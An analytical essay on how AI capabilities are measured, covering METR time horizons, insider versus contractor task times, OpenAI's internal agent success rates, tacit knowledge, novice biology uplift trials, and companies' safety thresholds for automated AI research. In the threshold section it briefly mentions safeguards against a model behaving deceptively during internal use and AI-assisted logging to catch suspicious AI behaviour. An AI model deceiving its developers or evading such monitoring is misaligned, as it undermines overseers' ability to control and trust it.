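Kwa and colleagues' timings of SWE-bench Verified problems show a similar pattern. Contractors averaged 33 minutes on four problems that annotators had put in the under-15-minute band, about eight times the 4 minutes METR had assigned to that band. They averaged 132 minutes on two problems in the one-to-four-hour band, to which METR had assigned 120 minutes. The sample is only six problems, and the comparison is with annotators' guesses instead of insiders' recorded times. Sorting by guesses also exaggerates the pattern, because problems that annotators badly underestimate end up in the shortest band.

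A fixed charge doesn't fully describe the effect either, because a longer task usually involves more of the project, so there is more to learn, and an insider's knowledge of what the team has already tried can save days. The penalty probably falls with task length, but more slowly than the last column of the table suggests. Timing the same contractors on a series of tasks in one repository would show how quickly it falls.

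Whether contractors take a constant multiple of maintainers' time or a fixed amount longer affects the trend as well as the level. If a model's horizon grows from 2 contractor-hours to 8, a constant ratio means it also grows fourfold in maintainers' time. If contractors instead take a fixed 80 minutes longer, the horizon grows tenfold in maintainers' time, from 40 minutes to 400, and AI systems would be catching up with maintainers faster than METR's chart indicates.

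An agent might also learn a project much faster than a person, because it can read thousands of messages, old bug reports and design documents in the time a new employee spends on a few. But it often doesn't have that material, because the company withholds it for security or nobody recorded the conversation. A 2025 Epoch AI essay gives the example of email. A model can write a good reply faster than any person, but it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job on offer or what the two correspondents agreed over lunch. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a system with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up such context as an employee does, since new hires start to be useful after about a month.

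One small experiment in their paper suggests that unfamiliar surroundings may not hurt people and machines equally. The task was to find a fact in a collection of research papers. The researchers replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and stopped mentioning which paper held the answer. Human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact name in the instructions, failed to find it because the file's name was slightly different, and guessed.

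### Trials with experienced developers

Another way to check benchmark results is to measure uplift, which is how much faster people work with an AI system than without it. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on projects they already knew. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

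The result is dated because the models were from early 2025, but familiarity helps to explain it, since the same agent can save a newcomer a lot of time while barely helping someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to review a model's attempt at one of their issues. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. On a 20-minute fix, it saves the maintainer 10 minutes of work on average, or 6.5 after the review. On a 5-minute fix, it saves only 2.5 minutes, which is less than the review takes, so the maintainer would be quicker alone. (Simple fixes are faster to review than the average, which might eliminate the loss.) A contractor who needs 81 minutes for that 5-minute fix and 8 minutes for the review would save more than half an hour on average.

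METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which newer models did seem to make developers materially faster, but METR no longer considers the method reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. For example, if AI would halve the time on four of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and make no difference to the other six, it would save her 20% overall, but the trial would find no saving if she withheld those four. METR therefore believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

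Many developers now also run several agents at once. Three tasks that each take two hours may take two hours in total when run at the same time, and a trial that times tasks one by one would not capture the time saved. METR has been exploring other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench counts a change to a program as a success if the project's tests pass. METR found in a March 2026 note that projects would not merge many such changes into their main code. Tests generally don't check whether code is readable, follows the project's conventions or duplicates something that already exists. Maintainers care about all of these because they will have to work with the code afterwards.

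A benchmark score based on tests therefore overstates how much finished work an agent produces. Some rejected changes may still have been useful, since human developers also get changes sent back and then revise them, but agents can't do this in a benchmark. People new to a project fail this kind of review too. Maintainers would have accepted only two of the four contractors' solutions in METR's study without comment. A fair test would give newcomers' code and agents' code the same review and the same number of revisions.

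The quality of human reviews also depends on the reviewers. When Kwa and colleagues had several people score the same solutions, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91%, and the contractors' at 50% to 60%. Judges need to know the project too, and people who do are scarce and have other work. Benchmark makers rely on automatic tests largely for this reason, even though, as Lee points out, people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a finished task was done well.

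### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can avoid some of these problems by counting how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. OpenAI's latest figures, published on 18 November 2026, show how often agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

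Nobody timed a person on these tasks. OpenAI explains in its earlier September report that an AI agent classified researchers' sessions as successes or failures where it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI used the estimated time a human would take as a stand-in for difficulty, but doesn't say in its description of the method whether this human already knows the project. The November report uses an updated method, so its rates are not directly comparable with those from September.

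OpenAI's September figures also leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 45 clearly fail and 15 are uncertain. The published rate would be 40 out of 85, or 47%, but the real one could be anywhere from 40% to 55%. The uncertain sessions probably differ from the rest, because it is easier to tell whether a training run started than whether an analysis was sound.

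Success varied more between types of work than between the two task lengths. The rates below come from OpenAI's report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, while the others are narrower tasks.

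| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it shows no trend. Naam's 80% horizon of about nine minutes for Google comes from this chart.

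### A gap of 33 to 41 times

Naam compares this figure, and his 16 minutes for OpenAI, with estimates based on benchmarks. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Among models that METR has measured, the 80% time horizon roughly doubled with every five extra points on the index. Converting the scores of the companies' models in this way gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

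His benchmark estimates work out to about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. Both extrapolate beyond the four-hour 80% horizon he cites for Claude Mythos Preview. Using four hours instead would make the gap 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. An error of five points on the index would halve or double either of his ratios.

Naam acknowledges that insiders are faster than METR's baseliners, but thinks this can't explain a gap of more than ten times. Familiarity could explain more of the gap than he allows. METR's contractors were especially slow on the kind of task that takes an insider 16 minutes. At 5 to 18 times as long, a newcomer would need between 80 minutes and 4.8 hours, which leaves a gap of only 2 to 7 times for OpenAI. This holds even if the slowdown shrinks on long tasks, because 16 minutes is within the range METR measured. But it depends on OpenAI's estimates being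 of an insider's hours. If they describe a generic skilled person, most of the gap remains.

Real tasks are also messier than METR's. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale and found that each extra point went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. If research tasks at OpenAI scored three points higher than METR's, a model that would otherwise succeed half the time would succeed about 26% of the time. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, that would make the horizon about 3.4 times shorter. This figure is only a rough guide. Kwa and colleagues chose the 16 features partly because they expected models to find them difficult, and the models they tested are now old.

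Changes in what researchers delegate also complicate the comparison. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March might come from such changes rather than better models. If monitoring runs made up a fifth of the delegated tasks and code for running finished models the rest, the overall success rate would be 36%. With an even split it would be 52%, even if the agents had not improved at either task. OpenAI's September report gives some reason to suspect such a shift, since it found notable growth in monitoring and technical help, where agents do best. But it also found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, which would lower the rate.

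Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. By mid-October, more than a tenth of researchers were running at least 16 agents at once at peak times. Someone with that many agents loses little by giving one a task it will probably fail, so a low success rate may partly reflect such attempts. METR's agents, by contrast, attempt every task in the collection, whether or not anyone would have delegated it. But researchers presumably keep back the work they are sure an agent would ruin, which makes the published rates overstate the agents' ability.

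Researchers may also ask for something vague or impossible, which lowers the success rates, whereas at least one person has checked that each METR task is possible. If 15% of OpenAI's requests were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 41% of the longer ones. A logistic curve through these corrected rates gives an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes instead of 16. Naam's OpenAI figure already allows for such requests and for faulty tools, so these requests can explain more of the gap only if his allowance is too small.

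Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The published rates support him at 80% but not at 50%. A curve through the two March rates gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October these were 2.2 hours and 16 minutes, so the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon barely grew. The 50% trend deserves more confidence, because both 80% values lie far below two hours, where the two rates provide no direct evidence.

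How human help is counted may matter most. OpenAI's November rates count only tasks that agents completed on their own, so even one remark from a researcher keeps a task from counting as a success. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If half of the successes in October also involved help, agents would have completed 70% of those tasks with help allowed, compared with 35% on their own. With the same slope as before, the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 2.5 hours, and Naam's 33-fold gap would fall to less than fourfold.

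Counting only unaided successes seems fair because METR's agents get no human help either, but their instructions include everything they need to know from the start. A researcher may give the same information halfway through, for example by explaining which of two datasets she meant. This completes the instructions, and treating it as the agent's failure makes the real work look harder than the benchmark. If she instead had to tell the agent that its analysis was wrong, Naam is right to count that as a failure. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing separate success rates for tasks that needed a clarification and tasks that needed a correction.

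## Testing judgement and hands-on skill

A researcher can specify in her instructions to an agent which of two datasets she means, but she may not be able to explain why she trusts one result and doubts another, or how she handles a delicate sample without ruining it. Much of this ability is tacit knowledge, which tests based on human time measure poorly.

### Copying a laser from its published description

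In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins showed how much a written description can leave out. He studied British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Although the builders were trained physicists and had the published articles, Collins found none who had made the laser work from written sources alone. Every successful builder had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough, and some laboratories failed even with good contacts.

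Early articles left out some of the necessary knowledge because nobody knew that it mattered. For example, they didn't mention the length of one electrical lead inside the laser, which had to be short. Builders who copied the layout of a working laser got a short lead by accident. Others arranged the parts differently, ended up with a longer lead, and could not get the laser to fire.

Collins found a slower case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion, and laboratories in the West took about 20 years to reproduce the result. An evaluator who timed the Moscow group would have recorded only how long the measurement took people who already knew how to make it. The Western groups' attempts before then would have been recorded as failures, which METR's method discards.

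### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why people have not put it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, assume everyone knows it, or not realise it matters, as with the laser's lead. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and a written rule would not help because she could not apply it fast enough. Collective tacit knowledge is held by a community. In traffic, for example, cyclists and drivers have to read each other's intentions using conventions that differ between countries and change over time. Collins thinks people can learn these conventions only by living among those who follow them.

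| Kind | In research and engineering | How a newcomer learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Why a team gave up on a method last year | Asking, visiting, or reading a better record |
| Somatic | Handling a fragile sample, hearing that a pump is about to fail, seeing at a glance that a training run has gone wrong | Practice |
| Collective | What evidence a field finds convincing, which questions it considers worth asking | Working among its members |

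Most skilled work draws on more than one kind of knowledge. AI researchers talk about "research taste", the ability to choose problems and methods that turn out well. Part of it is relational, since an experienced colleague knows of failed experiments that nobody published. Part is a trained ability to recognize patterns, and part is a sense of what other researchers will believe.

The kinds of knowledge also pose different problems for machines than for people. Collins attributes somatic knowledge to the limits of human bodies. A machine with fast enough sensors and motors can balance a bicycle by following explicit rules that no cyclist could use. He expected collective knowledge to be the hardest for machines, because nobody knew how to build one that could take part in a society as its members do. A task that people find hard because it needs steady hands may therefore be easy for a suitable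 machine, and preparation time would not reveal the difference.

### Why timing people fails

Judgement is difficult to test because an evaluator has to give all baseliners the same written task. Suppose the real task is to decide whether a surprising result deserves a month of further work. A baseliner from outside the field would have no basis for deciding from that instruction alone. But if the evaluator adds that the sample was small and that a similar effect disappeared when rechecked last year, the evaluator has already done most of the judging.

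Benchmark makers usually avoid the problem by choosing tasks that a program can score. In a list of limitations quoted by Transformer, METR also says that none of its original tasks involved working or competing with other agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource. This leaves out many situations in which a worker would need collective knowledge. Naam calls the result a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks.

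Without a clear pass mark, a task has no definite completion time. Someone asked to design a test of an AI system's honesty could produce a poor one in an afternoon, a decent one in two weeks and an excellent one in three months. Two evaluators with different standards could therefore rate the same assignment at four hours or at 500 hours. Evaluators can avoid this problem by fixing the time and comparing quality, as RE-Bench did, but someone still has to rate the quality.

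Even an expert cannot rate the quality of some decisions until much later. A researcher may choose between two research directions in an hour, but it may take six months to find out whether the choice was right. If a good researcher picks the better direction 60% of the time, an evaluator would need about 200 of her decisions to have an 80% chance of telling her apart from someone tossing a coin. To score each decision, somebody would also have to pursue both directions.

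Early ratings of research ideas can mislead. In 2024, reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out ideas of both kinds, assigned at random, and asked reviewers to score the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the experts' ideas, enough to eliminate their lead. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on an idea, for a total of over 4,300 hours of skilled work, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts behind METR's first time horizons. The model is now old, so the study is better evidence about early ratings than about what current systems can do.

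Completion time also leaves out preparation, which is nearly all of the time that good judgement takes. A senior researcher may need only ten minutes to see that an experiment cannot support its conclusion. If a model failed at this, a forecaster might wrongly conclude that it was worse than its time horizon implied.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

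Designing an evaluation is a sensible task for METR to set, because its staff do this work and would use a good design. The staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Those two findings conflict only if a design has to be useful to clear the bar. A manager might rate a job applicant's work sample as just good enough without wanting to use it, and METR's raters may have judged the designs similarly. The article quotes METR's phrase without defining the bar, so the safest reading is that the designs improved a good deal in a year but METR's staff still would not have used any of them.

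The significance of that zero depends on how many designs the models produced and how often people's designs succeed, and the article gives neither figure. Most ideas for new evaluations are probably not worth building, whether they come from people or models. If METR's staff found one human design in ten useful, they would have a 12% chance of rejecting all of 20 equally good model designs. With 50 designs, the chance would be 0.5%. The result also depends on who rates the designs, since one that is no use to METR might suit a company testing its own product.

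Judging philosophical arguments is an unusual test of research ability, but it is relevant because researchers often have to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that merely sounds good, with no quick experiment to settle the question. The models did worse than humans at judging the arguments.

Such a test has no answer key, so a common approach is to use the average of several experts' scores as the standard. The human benchmark is then how well one expert agrees with the others. If any two experts' scores have a correlation of r, the correlation between one expert's scores and the average of k others is

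c = r / √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

With r = 0.5 and four other experts, c is 0.63. A judge who knew exactly what experts in general think of each argument would reach 0.89. A model could therefore beat the typical expert on this measure by learning to predict the consensus, even if it could not follow the arguments. This bias favours the model, so if it still scored below people, the result would be hard to blame on the measure.

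Disagreement among raters also limits what the test can detect. When people scored solutions to METR's own coding issues, the contractors' scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6, while the maintainers' correlated at about 0.9. If the two groups were judging the same qualities, an evaluator would need to average six to nine contractors' ratings to match the reliability of one maintainer's. Expert time is therefore the main resource a judgement task requires, and the amount needed grows with the number of models compared.

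Labels such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" can show the direction of progress but not its rate, for the same reason that AISI's experience grades cannot show a rate. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models fell short on them.

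### When the original researchers are the judges

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two machine learning papers that had not yet come out, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

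A test that checked only whether the code ran would have given these agents a good score. Their engineering was better than their research, as we would expect if training on checkable work improves checkable skills first. But there were only two cases, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard on anyone who approaches it differently, so they might also have rejected a capable outsider's work. An evaluator could test this by asking a second human team to attempt the same question, then having the authors judge both results without knowing which was the agent's.

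In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It said that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's November report on its own work found that agents had cut the time needed to test experimental tools from several days to one, but still struggled with research judgement and with planning experiments. Work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

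Poor judgement in the researcher checking an agent's work raises the agent's measured success rate, because a researcher who cannot tell a sound analysis from a merely plausible one will count both as successes.

Who makes the decisions at a company is weaker evidence of what its agents could do. A company might keep people in charge of research priorities because its agents choose badly, because it thinks this is safer, or because its researchers prefer it. To tell these reasons apart, the company could have its agents record which experiments they would run next. It could then run a random sample of those experiments alongside the ones its researchers chose, and compare the results months later.

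### Hands-on skill

Tests of physical work give much lower scores than tests of software work. METR (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On its original software and research tasks, METR had measured the same model's horizon at 122 minutes, about 60 times as long.

An AI system can also contribute to physical work by advising the person doing it. Evaluators have studied this most in biology, where they want to know whether a model could help an untrained person do dangerous work. Written tests suggest that models know a lot about laboratory practice. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, designed to be hard to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's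 o3 scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks in a randomised trial. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet.

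| | Language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial provides no evidence that the models helped people to complete the whole sequence. With so few successes, it also cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The true difference could plausibly be anything from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the language-model group. Even if language models had doubled the chance of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about a quarter of the time.

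The results for single tasks are slightly more favourable to the models. The group that used them succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the data in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Since the range includes 1, the models may have had no effect or slightly reduced the chance of success.

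An uplift of 1.4 on each task would compound over a sequence. A beginner who has a 40% chance at each of three tasks, and must succeed at all of them, finishes 6.4% of the time. Raising each chance to 56% would increase that to 17.6%, which is 2.7 times as high. The trial found no such gain. Either the effect on each task was smaller than 1.4, or the people it helped were not close to finishing, or the result of four successes against five was bad luck.

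### Why written scores did not carry over

Somatic knowledge, the physical skill that comes from practice, explains part of the gap between results on the written test and in the laboratory. Someone can follow a correct instruction clumsily, and advice does not replace weeks of practice. The internet group could also watch videos, which show hand movements better than written answers do.

Poor questions may have hindered the novices as much as poor manual skill. An expert who asks a model why an experiment failed will mention the details that matter, but a beginner doesn't know which details those are, much as the laser builders did not know to ask about the length of a lead. Collins counts this mismatch as a form of relational tacit knowledge. The written test removes it because an expert has already chosen what to put in each question.

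Research on medical advice shows this can happen even when no physical skill is involved. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave about 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong. Language models working alone from the same descriptions named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a group that used whatever sources they liked. Those using the models often left out information the model needed or did not act on a good answer.

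If most of the gap comes from the novices' conversations with the model, better models could close it by asking the right questions or looking at photographs of the work. If most of it comes from the novices' lack of hands-on skill, progress will depend on practice, robots or simpler equipment. The trial by Hong and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, but a future trial could by adding a group of novices who can telephone an expert. If that group did much better than the group with language models, the quality of the advice would be the limit, and if it did no better, the limit would be hands-on skill.

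AISI found that AI made beginners far more likely to write a workable protocol. That task falls between the written test and the trial, because a person has to get useful information out of a model but doesn't have to carry out the protocol. A sequence of tests, from written questions to plans to supervised laboratory work, would show where a model's help stops being effective. Laboratory work is by far the most expensive stage, and its results arrive late. By the time Hong and colleagues published their trial results in February 2026, developers had released several newer generations of models.

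### Learning rules that nobody can state

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Michael Polanyi's idea to explain which jobs computers had replaced. He argued that a programmer can automate only work whose rules someone can state. Computers therefore took over work such as bookkeeping, while people kept doing tasks whose rules no one could state, such as recognising a chair or developing a hypothesis.

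Machine learning offers a way round the paradox, as Autor discussed, because a program can infer rules from examples without a developer having to state them. He found the results inconsistent in 2014, but they soon improved. Expert Go players often cannot explain why a move is good, yet in 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players after learning from millions of positions in human games and then playing against itself. Language models follow rules of grammar, tone and politeness that most native speakers could not list. This seriously challenges Collins's view of collective knowledge, since the models learned these social conventions from text without living among people.

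Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, suits Go because every game ends with a clear winner. MIT Technology Review, as summarized by Newsroom America, notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

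Ease of checking may not be the whole explanation. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, although a program scores that benchmark too. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on WeirdML's format, in which models have no access to external tools. If so, what developers choose to train for matters as well as what they can check. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the current leading models, too little to be confident that no change occurred.

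A program can learn some research judgement from past results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) trained a model on pairs of competing research ideas and their benchmark results to predict which idea in a pair would work better. On a set of pairs about language processing, the model was right 64% of the time and human experts 49%, which is about chance. This suggests that a machine can learn part of research taste from examples, and that experts have less of it than they might think. However, the model only had to choose between ideas that researchers already considered worth trying, with an agreed measure of success. There are no comparable results from which to learn which question to ask, or whether a benchmark measures anything important.

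Many researchers expect AI's programming skill to lead to other research skills. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in late summer 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a progression in which AI first helps with programming, then becomes more autonomous and eventually makes scientific discoveries. In the middle stage, AI handles parts of a project while people keep control of its overall direction. OpenAI described its own work in similar terms a year later. One participant from an AI company said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D".

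The results from METR and from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the exceptions implied by "almost" are substantial. The interviews record only what participants expect. The sample also leans towards people interested in the subject, because Field and colleagues recruited partly through publications and workshops on AI that improves itself, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. Still, agents that can already do the engineering would not surprise a participant who expected AI to develop judgement after engineering skill.

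Some tacit knowledge is also just unrecorded, so learning it takes no special method. Once people knew that the laser's lead had to be short, anyone could write that in a manual. Researchers at OpenAI now use coding agents throughout the day, and each time one of them explains why an old method failed or corrects an agent's plan, they leave a written record that the company could use in training or in a later agent's instructions. These records would give agents some of the relational knowledge they lack, first in companies that already use them heavily. They would help less with details that nobody notices. A transcript would not have included the length of the lead, but photographs of enough working and broken lasers might have revealed it.

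## Writing a capability threshold

A developer that wants to act on these measurements has to decide in advance which results would make it act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published policies for this, the first in September 2023. The policies describe AI research in similar terms, but their thresholds use different units, and crossing a threshold has much weaker consequences at some companies than at others.

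### Four companies' thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, defines two levels of AI self-improvement capability. A model reaches the lower level, High, when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches the upper level, Critical, when it can do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI would recognise this either by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by its models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months.

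Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, gives two ways to cross its threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capability, with automated research plausibly causing a substantial part of the increase.

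Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development, and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, for about the same cost.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is the only one of the four that still uses task length. It rates a model's autonomy as high if the model can complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days, or most programming tasks at an expert's level.

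| Threshold | Unit | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Level of experience | Tighter security and safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical | Role or speed | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Role or speed | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports |
| Google, acceleration | Speed | Security level 3 and a safety case |
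| Google, automation | Role | Security level 4 and a safety case |
| Microsoft, high | Task hours | Stronger security and safeguards |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google's security levels refer to a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND. Level 4 on that scale should stop most operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

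The danger in automated AI research begins inside the company, so a threshold that applies only once a model goes on sale is too late. All three companies with a research threshold address this internal risk to some extent. OpenAI's High rating calls for protection against a model that behaves deceptively while researchers use it heavily, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Google requires a safety case before it uses a model that has reached its research threshold for high-risk internal work, including automated AI research, but doesn't require one for further development of the model. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

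Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, such as security at about RAND's level 4. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It commits to delay only if it clearly has a significant lead, or if all its leading competitors can show that they have contained the risk and it cannot yet match them. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but under this policy an outsider can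 no longer tell from Anthropic's threshold whether development will stop.

### How the wording changed

In 2023 the companies mostly described their thresholds in terms of tasks. According to Anthropic's version history, its first policy tested a model's autonomy on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, one example of high autonomy was doing an internal research task that would take experienced engineers at least a month.

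In October 2024 Anthropic turned its autonomy threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt further evaluation, because it had concluded that a model with those abilities did not need stronger safeguards after all. It also added a threshold for AI research, which it split in March 2025 into one for fully automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating progress. By February 2026 it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had reached the entry-level threshold, and said that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

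Anthropic has revised the acceleration threshold twice since then. In April 2026 it explained that two years of progress in one meant twice the progress in AI capability, since readers could have taken it to mean twice the output per researcher. In July it addressed the case where AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year and would now rise by only 5 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled what the rate of progress would have been, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. It admitted in the same update that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

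Google's first framework, in May 2024, listed autonomy and machine learning research as separate domains, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. It gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of the lower research level. The current wording replaces that number with "substantially".

Over these three years, the companies began to define thresholds less by the tasks an AI can do and more by the roles it can fill and the speed of progress. The newer thresholds are closer to what the companies fear, but much harder to test.

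### Choosing a unit

Task hours are the easiest unit to measure and extrapolate. An evaluator can run the test on a new model within days, and an outsider can repeat it. But nothing in particular changes when a model becomes able to do an eight-hour task. The threshold in Anthropic's autonomy test, for example, was measurable but turned out not to mark a danger. Microsoft's threshold of several days also means little without a success rate, because the tasks a model completes 50% of the time can be several times as long as those it completes 80% of the time.

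A level of experience is easy to explain, but "mid-career" covers people of very different ability, and the research on hiring suggests that years of practice would be a poor guide to who is more able. OpenAI's wording also bases the threshold on the model's effect on researchers, which is different from whether it can do an engineer's job. Suppose a model does half of a researcher's work without taking any of her time but can't do the other half at all. She can spend all her hours on the second half and finish twice as much. She might have achieved the same with a full-time assistant, although the model could not do any engineer's job.

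Replacing a role is a better test of tacit knowledge, because a system that stands in for an employee for a year has to learn the project, pick up what colleagues tell it, and decide what to do next. Whether a system meets the threshold also depends on cost. If a team's work cost Google $10 million a year, an AI system that did it for $40 million would probably miss Google's "approximately comparable" costs, but the same ratio would satisfy Anthropic's limit of a factor of five. It is also unclear whether "any team" means one team or every team. The larger problem is timing, because a company that can replace its whole research staff has probably been using AI for most of their work for some time.

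The speed of progress is the measure most directly tied to the danger, because the fear is that new abilities will arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. In Anthropic's example of doubling that speed, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each start out growing threefold a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate of progress means making that 81-fold gain in one year.

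If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. That would take more than three times the research effort if returns diminish. For example, if algorithmic progress rose with the square root of effort, it would take nine times as much. An assistant for every researcher would at most double the workforce, so OpenAI's High level should come well before Anthropic's doubling.

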